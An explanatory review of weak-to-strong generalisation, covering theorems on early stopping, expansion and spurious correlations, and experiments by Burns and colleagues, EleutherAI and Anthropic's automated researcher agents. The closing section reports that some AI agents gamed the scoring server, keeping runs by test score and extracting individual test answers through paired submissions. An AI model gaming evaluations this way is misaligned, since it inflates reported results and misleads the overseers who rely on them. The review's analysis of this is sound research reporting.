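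Finding the right time to stop training may be hard in practice. The student's agreement with its teacher keeps rising until the end, so a developer could never tell when to stop from a held-out set with the teacher's labels. The developer needs trusted labels or advance knowledge of the target.

Even perfect timing has a limit. Oliveira and Paquette set the mean square of the target to 1 and prove that

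student's risk ≥ (teacher's risk)².

Suppose the target consists of components that are all equally hard, and the teacher's risk is 0.1. The teacher's neurons are random, and their average output over all possible draws would be 90% of the target. The shortfall contributes 0.1² = 0.01 to the risk. The other 0.09 comes from the particular neurons the teacher drew. This error is spread over many other components, and early stopping can remove almost all of it. The shortfall is in the target's own components, so the student inherits it. A teacher with a risk of 0.1 can therefore produce a student with a risk of about 0.01, but a teacher with a risk of 0.9 can't produce a student with a risk below 0.81.

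The student comes close to the limit if the target has a single level of complexity. If the target mixes several levels, the student may be unable to do so, because each level may require a different stopping time. Oliveira and Paquette prove these statements for formulas that approximate the networks' risks. For networks with ReLU activation, they assume that the random features behave like Gaussian ones. Their simulations match the formulas closely.

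### A teacher close to guessing

*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) describes a student that seems to escape this limit. The task is to sort examples into two classes. The teacher trains on n correct labels and does barely better than chance. It then labels a much larger set for the student. The student can express everything the teacher has learned, and it fits all of these labels exactly. Its error rate approaches zero if the set is large enough, but if the set is too small, the student also does no better than chance.

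The student's features make this possible. Wu and Sahai assume that the direction separating the true classes is among the highest-variance directions, and that it stands out more in the student's features than in the teacher's. When the student fits the labels with the smallest possible coefficients, it relies mostly on high-variance directions. It spreads the rest of the fit over a huge number of other directions, where the contributions nearly cancel on new examples, an effect statisticians call benign overfitting.

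The result is compatible with the quadratic limit because classification depends only on the sign of a score. If a student keeps 1% of the correct signal and far less of everything else, its scores almost always have the right sign. Its squared error is still about 0.98, since it misses 99% of the signal. A very weak teacher may therefore be good enough for classification but useless for predicting a quantity.

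In some versions of the model, the strong student would also do no better than guessing if it trained directly on the n correct labels. Training on the teacher's labels then works better than training on the correct ones, which is the practical test that *Discrepancies are Virtue* proposed. But the favourable features are an assumption, and real pre-training may not emphasise the direction that a task needs.

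### Improvements that grow with the data

Part of a teacher's error is variance, which would change if the teacher were trained on a different sample. *Discrepancies are Virtue* analyzes this part when the teacher and student each rely on a small set of features, as fine-tuned models often appear to do. The student inherits the teacher's variance in the features that both use. It reduces the variance in features that only the teacher uses, because the teacher's mistakes there act like noise in the student's training labels. A teacher and student that use different features can therefore be a better pair than two similar models.

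*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such gains persist as the amount of data grows. A scaling law describes how fast the error falls, often as a power of the number of examples. A hundred times more data reduces the error tenfold if the exponent is 0.5 and 25-fold if it is 0.7. Ildiz and colleagues had earlier found that a student without a ridge penalty could not improve the exponent.

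A student trained with a penalty can sometimes improve on the teacher's exponent, the rate at which error falls. If variance dominates the risk of a poorly tuned teacher, a student with the right penalty and size always achieves a better exponent. If bias dominates, because the teacher smooths too much or has too few features, the exponent improves only in some cases. The student can reach the best rate that any method can guarantee even when the teacher's error doesn't fall at all. But if the teacher is already optimally tuned, the student can't improve on its exponent. Developers who can tune the teacher well may therefore gain less from the student than the most striking cases suggest.

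### Does the student have to be stronger?

In most of these results, the student has some advantage, such as more neurons, better features or a better penalty. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a student with none of these advantages. Teacher and student are linear models with the same p features, and both use the smallest coefficients that fit their training data exactly, with no penalty or early stopping. The teacher trains on n noisy labels, and the student trains on the teacher's predictions for m new examples.

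A student trained on m examples can copy the teacher's p coefficients exactly if m is at least p. If m is smaller, the student keeps only the part of the teacher's coefficient vector that lies in the span of its examples. On average, it keeps more of the high-variance directions than of the low-variance ones. This can make the student better than the teacher if the teacher's errors are larger relative to the signal in low-variance directions. If all directions have the same variance, the student keeps the same share of signal and error, so the selection doesn't help.

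In simulations with 400 features and 200 noisy labels, the student overtook its teacher at about 17 pseudo-labels. In theory, it loses this advantage by 400 pseudo-labels. When the labels were noisier and the variances fell more steeply from one direction to the next, the student was better than the teacher with one or two pseudo-labels, worse with 3 to 29, and better again with 30 or more.

An equally capable student can therefore beat its teacher in this model, but not in the second model that Zeinalpour and Najafi study. There the labels have no noise, and the teacher makes mistakes only because it has too few random features. The student can beat the teacher only if it has more features and a suitable number of pseudo-labels. In one setting with 400 inputs, the teacher has 16 features and the student has 320. According to the formulas, the student does better than the teacher with between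 about 45 and 143 pseudo-labels, and again with more than about 650.

The two models also differ in other ways, but together they suggest that the answer depends on where the teacher's mistakes come from. If they come from noise in its training data, a second round of training can filter them out even if the student is no more capable than the teacher. If the teacher can't represent the target, the student must be able to. A stronger model needn't be larger. Charikar and colleagues found that with little training data, a less flexible model can learn better features and so be the stronger of the pair.

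Moniri and Hassani take a less favourable view of students with more features than examples and no penalty, because such students lose information that the teacher had learned. Zeinalpour and Najafi agree that they lose it, but show that the loss helps when it removes more error than signal. Geng, Hansen and Li (2026) call weak-to-strong generalisation "nearly inevitable" in linear models in the title of their paper. Zeinalpour and Najafi say that result depends on stopping training early, so it wouldn't cover students trained until they fit every label.

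Some evidence from language models is consistent with this. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study of distillation (training one model on another's outputs) by Busbridge and colleagues. Beyond a certain number of teacher-labelled examples, the student's advantage shrank towards zero, even when the student was much larger than its teacher. The study doesn't establish the cause, and the exact thresholds for linear models don't apply to it.

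### From linear models to language models

Nearly all these theorems assume that the student's features stay fixed and that training only changes how it weights them. In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) defend using linear models as a stand-in for fine-tuning. They cite earlier theory showing that very wide networks train almost like linear models, and experiments by Malladi and colleagues in which a similar approximation described the fine-tuning of language models. The linear approximation is most plausible when training changes a large model only slightly.

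However, Burns and colleagues obtained larger gains when fine-tuning could change the features than when it adjusted only a final layer. Once the features change, we can no longer use the set of functions that the student can express at a given moment to predict which errors it will filter out. Li and Cai's formulas also don't hold if developers adjust the learning rate or stopping time separately for each set of labels, as they often do.

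The theorems about misfit assume that training finds the best or nearly the best function available to the student. The results on early stopping, benign overfitting and limited pseudo-labels rely on idealised data, often with Gaussian inputs and directions neatly ordered by variance. They also assume that the teacher is a simple model trained on mostly sound data. A person who labels essays may consistently prefer confident prose, and a language model trained on millions of essays can almost certainly represent that preference. None of the mechanisms described here would reliably remove it.

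Theorists have begun to relax the assumption of fixed features. *From Linear to Nonlinear* analyses a linear image network that teaches a two-layer nonlinear one, on artificial data with signals of varying difficulty. Moniri and Hassani study a nonlinear student that learns easy features of a task from its teacher and draws on its own pre-training for hard ones that the teacher can't capture. Their setup comes closer to Burns and colleagues' idea that a weak teacher draws out abilities the student already has, but it assumes that pre-training has made the hard features available.

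## How the structure of the data corrects wrong labels

A student that could reproduce all its teacher's mistakes may still correct some of them if it gives similar examples the same answer. Suppose the teacher is a rule that mislabels one film review but labels most similar reviews correctly. A student that gives them all the same label can't copy the mistake without getting the other reviews wrong too. The idea comes from research on learning from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones.

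### Two views of one example

Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, considered how a program could learn to recognise the home pages of university teachers when unlabelled web pages are plentiful but labelling them takes human effort. Each page has two kinds of information, or views: the words on the page and the words in links to it. From a few labelled pages, one classifier might learn that "research interests" in the text suggests a teacher's page, and another that "my advisor" in a link does. In co-training, each classifier then labels new pages for the other to train on.

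Suppose that 10% of pages belong to teachers, and that links with the text "my advisor" point to 30% of those pages and to 1% of the others. This clue is a poor source of labels, because it misses 70% of the teachers' pages and almost a quarter of the pages it picks out belong to someone else. But if, among pages of the same class, the wording of the links is unrelated to the wording of the page, the clue's errors are random for a classifier that sees only the page. The informativeness J is 0.29, so with enough pages and the right cut-off the text classifier can become almost perfect. Blum and Mitchell prove more generally that, under this independence assumption, unlabelled data alone can raise any predictor that is slightly better than chance to any desired accuracy, as long as the correct rule is of a kind that a student can learn despite random noise. They find the assumption somewhat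 plausible, since different people write pages and links, but admit that such a strong result is a reason to doubt it.

They also describe a case that doesn't need independence. If either view alone determines the class, two pages with identical text must belong to the same class, and so must any page with the same link wording as one of them. Pages connected by such matches form a chain, and one correct label determines the class of every page in it. The number of labels needed therefore depends on the number of separate chains, which can be far smaller than the number of pages.

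In self-training, a model labels new examples and then trains on its own labels. Yarowsky used a similar method to decide whether "plant" means a factory or a living thing. A document nearly always uses the word in only one sense, so a classifier that recognises the factory sense in one sentence can give the same label to every other "plant" in that document and learn new contexts from them. Blum and Mitchell treat this as co-training, with the document as one view and the surrounding words as the other.

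### Mistakes and gaps

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, extend this reasoning to examples that are similar but don't share an identical view. Their teacher is a crude rule for sorting film reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise gives no label. A student trained on these labels can make fewer mistakes than the rule on the reviews it labels (pseudo-label correction) and can also do well on the reviews it leaves unlabelled (coverage expansion).

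The rule always gives the same review the same label, so its errors are not random and theories of random noise don't apply. A student could still correct such errors if it gives similar reviews the same answer. In a hypothetical example, the rule mislabels 200 of 1,000 positive reviews, which fall into 100 groups of ten. The reviews in each group are so similar that the student gives them all the same answer, the one that fits most of the group's labels. The student's answers therefore depend on how the 200 errors are distributed among the groups.

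| Mislabelled reviews | Student disagrees with the rule | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in each of 100 groups | 20% | 0% |
| 10 in each of 20 groups | 0% | 20% |
| 8 in each of 25 groups | 5% | 25% |

The student corrects all of the teacher's mistakes when they are scattered, but keeps them all when they fill whole groups, as with the wolf-blind teacher, which mislabeled every wolf. In the last row, the student also rejects the few correct labels in the affected groups, so it ends up worse than its teacher.

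### Expansion

Real examples don't fall into neat groups, so Lang and colleagues give each example a neighbourhood, such as all its paraphrases. Any definition will do if it is symmetric, so that x is a neighbour of y whenever y is a neighbour of x. Now take two sets of examples, A and B. The pair satisfies expansion with constants c and q if every subset U that makes up more than a share q of B has

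P(N(U) | A) > c · P(U | B),

where N(U) contains all neighbours of the examples in U. With c = 0.8, for instance, any half of B must have neighbours that make up more than 40% of A. The theorems require this only for subsets that some available student could produce by being right or wrong on them.

For pseudo-label correction, take the reviews of one true class that the rule labels. A contains the mislabelled ones and B the correctly labelled ones. Let α be the rule's error rate, which must be below one half, D the share of these reviews on which the student disagrees with the rule, and b the share of the rule's mistakes that the student corrects. Each disagreement is either a correction or a new mistake, so the student makes new mistakes on a share D − αb of the reviews. It also keeps a share α − αb of old ones. With two classes, this gives

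student's error = D + α − 2αb.

Suppose the student is robust, meaning that it gives every review the same answer as all its neighbours. If it is right about a correctly labelled review, it is then also right about any mislabelled neighbours of that review. Expansion therefore makes b at least c times the share of correctly labelled reviews that the student gets right. The theorem requires the student to agree with the rule often enough for that share to be at least three quarters, so b is at least 0.75c. If the student is not robust on a share R of the reviews, the full bound is

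student's error ≤ D + α(1 − 1.5c) + 2αR/(1 − 2α).

The theorem requires that the student disagree with the rule or fail to be robust on at most (1 − α + 3cα)/4 of the reviews, and that q be below 0.75(1 − 2α). Without expansion, the best general bound is D + α, which is never below the teacher's error. Expansion lowers this bound by 1.5cα. In the scattered case above, c is almost 1 and the bound is 10%, though a tighter version of the theorem gives the true value, 0%. In the other two cases, c is 0 because most correctly labelled reviews have no mislabelled neighbours, and D + α equals the student's error.

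A low D alone doesn't show that a student is accurate, since a student that copies the rule has a D of 0. But if c is large, such a student must give different answers to many neighbouring reviews, which makes R large. The theorem describes students that can't fit the teacher's mistakes without giving neighbouring reviews different answers.

The argument for coverage expansion runs in the other direction. Suppose the student is robust and gets a share m of the unlabelled reviews wrong. It is then also wrong on their neighbours among the correctly labelled reviews, where each mistake is a disagreement with the rule. On the unlabelled reviews that it gets right, it is also right about mislabelled neighbours, which again means disagreement. If the unlabelled reviews expand to both kinds of labelled review at the same rate c, then

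D ≥ cm(1 − α) + c(1 − m)α, and so m ≤ (D − cα) / (c(1 − 2α)).

With α = 0.1, c = 0.8 and D = 0.15, the student's error on reviews it never saw labels for is at most 11%. The full theorem takes the larger of this bound and q, then adds R(1 + α/(1 − 2α)), with R now measured on the unlabelled reviews. The theorem also requires D + R to be below c(1 − q − α). Blum and Mitchell's setting is the special case with c = 1 and q = R = 0.

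Earlier theorems of this kind required the student to give nearly every example the same label as all its neighbours, which trained networks seldom do. Lang and colleagues also prove versions for students that give most examples the same label as most of their neighbours, but these versions require that the expansion not depend on a few rare connections between examples.

### Checking expansion on film reviews

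Lang and colleagues tested these conditions on IMDb, a standard collection of film reviews. The student was a linear classifier that used the output of SentenceBERT, a pre-trained network that turns a text into a list of numbers. The researchers generated neighbours with a paraphrasing model. To get an unlabelled neighbour, they stopped the model from writing "incredible" or "horrible". To get a correctly labelled neighbour for a mislabelled review, they had GPT-4 rewrite one sentence so that it included the right word.

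Nobody knows an efficient way to find the subset that expands least. The researchers instead trained students on many different samples, measured the expansion of the sets each student produced, and took the lowest value. The table shows the results, where each error comes from the worst of five training runs.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion c, correct to mislabelled | 0.85 | 0.50 |
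| Rule's error | 11% | 33% |
| Student's disagreement with the rule | 12% | 29% |
| Bound on the student's error | 5% | 37% |
| Student's actual error | 4% | 35% |
| Bound on unlabelled reviews | 37% | 33% |
| Actual error on unlabelled reviews | 16% | 29% |

As the bounds suggested, the student corrected more than half of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net correction on positive ones. On unlabelled reviews, it did much better than guessing in both classes.

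This evidence is encouraging but limited to one dataset and one rule. The search may have missed the subset with the least expansion, in which case the true bounds are higher. The bounds for labelled reviews also match the tighter formula with R set to zero, which assumes that the student never changes its answer between paraphrases. For negative reviews, this assumption doesn't have to hold exactly, because by the same formula the bound stays below the rule's 11% as long as the student is robust on about three quarters of the reviews.

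### Pre-training decides what counts as similar

The student's representation, the description it computes for each example, largely determines which examples it treats alike. Lang and colleagues compare the SentenceBERT student with one that only counts words. This second student can put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", which reproduces the rule exactly but gives it no basis for classifying reviews that contain neither word. SentenceBERT gives similar representations to two reviews that praise a film in different words, even though their word counts may not overlap at all.

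A student whose representation comes from pre-training should therefore gain more from weak labels as pre-training progresses. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using two families of language models, Pythia and OLMo, whose developers released checkpoints (saved copies) from throughout pre-training. They used 154 checkpoints of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and 317 of an OLMo model with 7 billion. Teacher models with about a billion parameters labelled which of two responses was more helpful or more harmless. The researchers then trained only a final linear layer of the student on these labels, leaving its pre-trained features unchanged.

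Early checkpoints, roughly the first 15 for Pythia, failed to beat the teacher. Accuracy then rose and levelled off with some fluctuation. Yao and colleagues describe this as a phase transition, which suggests an abrupt change, but they also write that performance "progressively improves". A steadily rising curve would also cross a fixed teacher's accuracy, so the crossing alone is not evidence of an abrupt change.

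They also measured how well a linear classifier could predict the relevant concept from each checkpoint's features. For Pythia on the harmlessness task, this measure explained about 90% of the variation in the student's accuracy and predicted it better than the usual pre-training loss did. Some of that correlation is expected, because the student was itself a linear classifier on the same features. A student that could change its features might depend less on how the concept was represented at the start.

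Their theory explains why a student without pre-training can fail completely. The target depends on one direction in a space with d dimensions, and a random starting direction has a correlation of only about 1/√d with it, or 0.01 for d = 10,000. If the target is hard enough and the number of examples is proportional to d, a student that starts there makes no progress even on correct labels. The theory represents pre-training as a search for the direction in which the data vary most. If this direction is close enough to the target, training on weak labels moves the student closer until the teacher's bias stops it. The proof guarantees this only if the student starts within a certain angle of the target, which ranges from 0.6 to 6.1 degrees depending on the network's activation function. In simulations, training worked from up to about 50 degrees away.

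Yao and colleagues call pre-training an essential prerequisite, but that holds only for settings like the one they study. Medvedev and colleagues' student models beat their teachers without any pre-training. Yao and colleagues accept such results and present pre-training as the mechanism that matters for language models.

### Learning hard features from easy ones

Lang and colleagues' theorems describe students that fit the labels and respect neighbourhoods, but don't show that ordinary training produces such a student. *From Linear to Nonlinear* analyses the training itself, for a linear image network that teaches a nonlinear one. Its images contain easy features, hard features or both. A dog's face might be an easy feature, and its tail a hard one because it is small or seldom visible. In the paper's model, a hard feature can also appear with its sign reversed, like a tail that may be lighter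 or darker than the background. A linear network adds these opposite signals together and they cancel, so it does no better than chance on images that contain only hard features.

The teacher can still correctly label an image that shows both face and tail, because the face is enough. The student learns from these images that the tail also indicates a dog, so it can recognise dogs from the tail alone. Images with both features connect those with only one, much as a web page in co-training connects the words in its text with the words in links to it.

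In one experiment, 40% of the images had only easy features, 30% only hard ones and 30% both. The teacher scored 85.1%, as expected if it guesses on the hard images and is right on the rest. Of the images with a hard feature, about three quarters therefore had correct labels. The result depended on how many images the teacher labelled for the student:

- With 75 images, the student fitted every label but was no better than the teacher on new images.
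- With 2,000, it fitted the labels, including the wrong ones, and still beat the teacher.
- With 20,000, it became almost perfect early in training, while it still disagreed with the wrong labels. Further training undid the gain.

The wrong labels gain influence late in training, which is also when models memorise random noise. The paper proves the early success but supports the later decline only with experiments and an informal argument.

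A test on altered images of handwritten digits gave less clear results. The student's accuracy was 1.4 percentage points below its teacher's with 500 images, 2.4 points above with 1,000 and 0.7 points above with 2,500. These differences fit the predicted rise and fall, but the student's accuracy varied by about as much between runs.

The nonlinear student in this analysis has no pre-training and learns its features from scratch. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) study a pre-trained student that has to learn a reward with a separate component for each of several tasks. Each component depends on one direction in a d-dimensional space, and pre-training has narrowed that direction down to an s-dimensional subspace. A teacher that specialises in one task scores inputs that come mostly from that task's subspace.

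Awano and Suzuki prove that the student finds the right direction after about s^1.5 examples, whatever the value of d. With d = 10,000 and s = 100, that is about 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Without knowledge of the subspace, any method would need about 10,000. The result supports Burns and colleagues' idea that weak labels draw out what a model has already learned. It doesn't explain how the student becomes more accurate than its teacher on the task, because the teacher's error limits the guaranteed precision.

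The student also keeps the features used for other tasks, if those tasks have enough neurons. Standard fine-tuning on correct rewards makes it forget features that resemble the target. But standard fine-tuning also uses different inputs, which come from the whole space, so the proof doesn't show that the weak labels protect the other features.

### When the background misleads

Similar examples don't always share an answer. Most photographs of cows show pastures and most photographs of camels show deserts, so a model that relies on the background may group a camel on grass with the cows. This correlation is called spurious because the background usually goes with the right answer but doesn't determine it. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) study when a student can still outperform a teacher trained on such data.

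The answer depends heavily on the share of minority examples, such as camels on grass. Let m_T be that share in the teacher's training data, m_S the share in the data that the teacher labels for the student, and m_test the share in the test data. In a linear model where the student has plenty of pseudo-labels and represents the background in a completely different way from the teacher, the risks are proportional to

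teacher: p + M(m_test − m_T)²

student: 1 + M(m_S − m_T)².

Here p is one more than the number of background features the teacher uses, and M measures how far apart the two groups are in those features. The student can't reproduce the teacher's use of the background, so it learns the teacher's average behaviour over the student's data. The teacher is most reliable on a mix of backgrounds like the one it trained on, so the student picks up the least error from the teacher when m_S equals m_T.

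With p = 2, M = 20, a test set with equal groups and a teacher trained with 40% minority examples, the teacher's risk is 2.2. The student's risk is 1 if its own data also contain 40% minority examples, but 2.8 if they contain only 10%, and more pseudo-labels would not help. If the student represents the background exactly as the teacher does, it inherits all of the teacher's risk.

Liu and colleagues then tested five pre-trained vision models on four image collections, including one that shows waterbirds and landbirds against typical and atypical backgrounds. They trained only the final layer of each model. Students did better with more minority examples if their teacher had learned from balanced data. But when the teacher had learned from the original data, with at most 5% minority examples, students did worse as their own data became more balanced. A developer who collects balanced data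 for the student without changing the teacher may therefore make the student less accurate.

Their remedy trains the student a second time, using only the examples on which it was most confident after the first round. It also replaces cross-entropy with a loss that punishes disagreement less severely,

(1 − s^r) / r,

where s is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's label and r is a setting between 0 and 1. If s is 0.01, cross-entropy gives a loss of 4.6, while this loss with r = 0.7 gives 1.4. A wrong label thus has less power to overturn a confident answer. The method doesn't require anyone to record which examples belong to the minority.

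Accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons, by an average of 4% to 12% relative to ordinary training, depending on the image collection. All three exceptions combined a biased teacher with balanced data for the student. In that setting, removing the selection step lowered average accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 points, while going back to cross-entropy lowered it by at most 1 point. The confident examples included fewer from the minority, so selecting them brought the student's data closer to the teacher's.

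## Weak-to-strong experiments with language models

Most of the theory in the last two sections concerns small or simplified students, but the experiments that gave weak-to-strong generalisation its name used some of the largest language models of 2023. Burns and colleagues wanted to study the future problem of supervising models more capable than people. If such a model wrote a million lines of complicated code, nobody could reliably judge whether the code was safe to run or did what the user had asked. The experiments use a small model in place of the person and a large existing model in place of the future one. Researchers have the correct answers, so they can measure how well the supervision works.

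### Three training runs

Each experiment had three training runs. A small model learned from correct answers to half of a dataset and then labeled the other half. A large model, the student, learned from these labels. A second copy of the large model learned from correct answers, and its performance was the ceiling used to calculate the performance gap recovered (PGR). All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pre-training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pre-training the smallest.

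The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, converted to yes/no questions. The chess task was to find the best next move in a puzzle, and the reward-modelling task was to predict which of two ChatGPT responses a person had preferred.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
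| Chess | Near 0% with the weakest teachers, sometimes over 40% when teacher and student are close in size | PGR falls |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Little improvement |

A positive PGR doesn't always mean that the teaching helped. The large models had seen many chess games in pre-training and could solve some puzzles without fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on labels from a much weaker teacher, some of them solved fewer puzzles than before. They still beat the teacher, so their PGR was positive.

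Burns and colleagues tested a method they call bootstrapping, in which a small model teaches a slightly larger one, which teaches the next, and so on up to the largest. In chess, this worked better than having the small model teach the largest directly, and it helped the largest students most. In preliminary tests, it brought only small gains on the language tasks and none in reward modelling.

The poor result in reward modelling matters because developers use reward models to train chatbots. One possible reason for it is that a pre-trained model has no clear internal representation of which response people would prefer. First training the student to predict the text of ChatGPT conversations, without the ratings, raised its PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points. The ceiling model had the same extra training, so a lower ceiling doesn't explain the gain.

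When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy in reward modelling often peaked before it had seen every training example once. It can't have been memorising labels it had not yet seen, so the later decline suggests that it was learning the teacher's systematic errors. Stopping training at the peak raised PGR by about 5 points, but finding the peak requires correct answers. On the language tasks, stopping at the peak gave a PGR 10 points higher than stopping when the student agreed most with the teacher on held-out questions.

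Other researchers report much better results from weak preference labels. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained small models of up to 500 million parameters on 30% of a set of human comparisons and used these models to label the rest. They then trained a larger model with direct preference optimisation, weighting each pair by 2(p − 0.5), where p is the teacher's probability for the response it prefers. A pair with p = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.8, and one with p = 0.55 gets 0.1. The resulting model scored higher than one trained on human labels.

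This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because Afzali and colleagues ran each experiment only once and used another reward model as the judge. The score is the share of requests on which the judge prefers the model's response after preference training to the response before it. The two models also had different starting points, because each had first learned to imitate the responses that its own labels favoured. If each was compared with its own starting point, part of the better-scoring model's advantage may come from a worse start. Burns and colleagues had also tried keeping only the teacher's most confident labels. This helped when the labels were about 60% accurate but stopped helping at around 70% to 80%. Preference labels from small models are often about 60% accurate, which may be why confidence is more useful for selecting them.

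### The confidence loss

A student that knows more than its teacher is often right when the two disagree, but ordinary training penalises every disagreement. Burns and colleagues therefore added a second term to the loss:

loss = (1 − α) · CE(student, teacher's label) + α · CE(student, student's own answer).

CE is the cross-entropy, and the student's own answer is its current prediction rounded to 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". This is the same as training the student on a weighted average of the two.

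Suppose the correct answer to a question is "yes". The teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.4, and the student, which has learned from many other questions, gives it 0.9. Ordinary training pulls the student towards 0.4, and so towards the wrong answer. With α = 0.75, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85, so the student still answers "yes". But if the student had given "yes" a probability below 0.5, the target would be 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.1, which is further from the correct answer than the teacher's 0.4. The method therefore helps only when the student's answers are usually better than the teacher's.

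Two details make this more likely. The weight α starts at zero and reaches its full value after the first fifth of training, so the student first learns from the teacher what the task is. The cut-off for rounding also changes with each batch so that half of the student's answers count as "yes". This stops the student from becoming confident in the same answer to every question, but it relies on knowing that the two answers are equally common.

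With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student agreed with its teacher less often, mainly on questions the teacher had got wrong. Small students did slightly worse with this loss than with ordinary training. The loss also failed on some datasets, including some where larger models did worse even when trained on correct answers.

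Several methods with good theoretical support did not help. Lang and colleagues' theory of expansion suggests that a student should improve if it gives paraphrases the same answer. Burns and colleagues rewarded this consistency on a few language datasets and saw no improvement. A noise-tolerant loss like the one Liu and colleagues later used on images did no better than cross-entropy, and neither did stronger penalties on the student's parameters. Burns and colleagues did not tune these methods carefully, so the results are only weak evidence against them.

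### A replication with open models

EleutherAI's replication used Qwen1.5 0.5B, with half a billion parameters, as the teacher and Llama 3 8B, with eight billion, as the student. The student outperformed its teacher on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The basic effect therefore doesn't require OpenAI's models or a teacher and student from the same model family.

Improving on ordinary training proved harder. EleutherAI tried several changes:

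- A trained student relabelled its own training data, and a fresh copy of the same model learned from the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent gain.
- Two other losses also failed to beat cross-entropy convincingly. One rewarded the student for being confident, and the other skipped examples on which it was already confident.
- Simple classifiers that read the pre-trained student's internal activations learned to predict the teacher's labels. The group used them to answer the test questions directly, to replace the labels, or to remove the 10% of examples on which classifier and teacher disagreed most. All three usually did worse than ordinary training.

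Only the confidence loss looked promising. It did better than cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.135), so it must have done worse by a fairly large margin on the others. This is consistent with Burns and colleagues, who also saw little benefit at about this combination of model sizes.

EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already draw out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. Later researchers found much more room for improvement on a different task.

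### Automated researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to AI agents. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot responses people prefer. The test included questions from the datasets used in training and from two others. Anthropic's shorter account, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), adds further results.

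Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods: training the student on all of the teacher's labels, training it only on the teacher's confident labels, using the student's own answers without a teacher, and training the student to write critiques that help the teacher judge. The best method reached a PGR of 0.23.

Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days. Each had its own computing environment, but they shared findings on a forum and could copy one another's code. They could also submit predictions to a server that returned the PGR. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97 after a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000. Each agent had started with a different vague suggestion, such as changing the weights of the training examples. When agents started without these suggestions, they soon settled on similar ideas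 and reached less than three times the human result.

One of the discovered methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how often the teacher is wrong on each kind of example. It resembles Dawid and Skene's algorithm for medical records, but lets the error rates vary from one example to the next. It works in five steps:

1. The method asks the untrained student which of two responses is better, using several wordings and both orders. The average answer serves as a first guess at the truth.
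2. For each pair, it records how confident the teacher is, how strongly the student prefers one response, how much that preference changes with the wording, and whether the two models agree.
3. From these four quantities it predicts the teacher's true-positive and false-positive rates on that pair. It chooses the prediction rule that makes the teacher's actual labels most probable.
4. It combines the first guess with the teacher's label, giving the label more weight where the teacher seems reliable, and trains the student on the resulting probabilities.
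5. It replaces the first guess with the trained student's predictions and repeats the estimation and the training. It does this twice.

Suppose the student's first guess gives response A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher chooses B. If the teacher is right 60% of the time on such pairs, whichever response is better, the chance that A is better becomes

(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.61,

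so the method overrules the teacher. If the teacher is right 90% of the time on such pairs, the chance falls to 0.21 and the teacher's choice stands.

The method uses no correct labels, so it can estimate the teacher's reliability only by comparing the teacher with the student. If both rate longer responses higher without good reason, their agreement will look like evidence that the teacher is reliable. The same problem arises with any sources that share errors.

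### From chat to other tasks

The researchers next applied two of the agents' methods to two new tasks, judging whether solutions to maths and programming problems were correct. They allowed changes to the settings but not the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 in maths and 0.47 in programming, which Anthropic put at about double the human-tuned result. The second method reached 0.75 in maths but made the student worse in programming. It relied heavily on what the student could do before training, and the student was much weaker at judging code.

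The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial Anthropic model. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the results had "vanished in production". This is accurate for the method tested, but a different method had probably produced the score of 0.97. Anthropic call the tested method the most effective one, while Wen and colleagues identify it as the one that models the teacher's error rates, which had a PGR of 0.78.

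Wen and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the failure. When they asked the large model to choose between two responses with a single letter, its preferences were too weak to correct many labels. If the first guess is close to 50%, the calculation above returns the teacher's choice with less confidence. They suspect that letting the model reason before it chooses would have worked better, but they haven't tested this.

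### Scores that a weak teacher could not supply

The agents reached 0.97 with help from the correct answers to the test questions, so the figure does not show what a weak teacher can achieve on its own. The answers never appeared in the training data, but the server used them to calculate each PGR. The agents could ask for as many scores as they liked, and they kept the ideas that scored well and dropped the rest. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set, the data that developers use to choose between versions of a model.

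Choosing the best of many attempts inflates a score even if nobody cheats. Some agents went further and trained the same method with many random starting points, kept the model with the highest score, and used it to train the next generation. Others extracted individual answers by submitting two sets of predictions that differed on only one question. The set with the higher score had the right answer to that question. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about.

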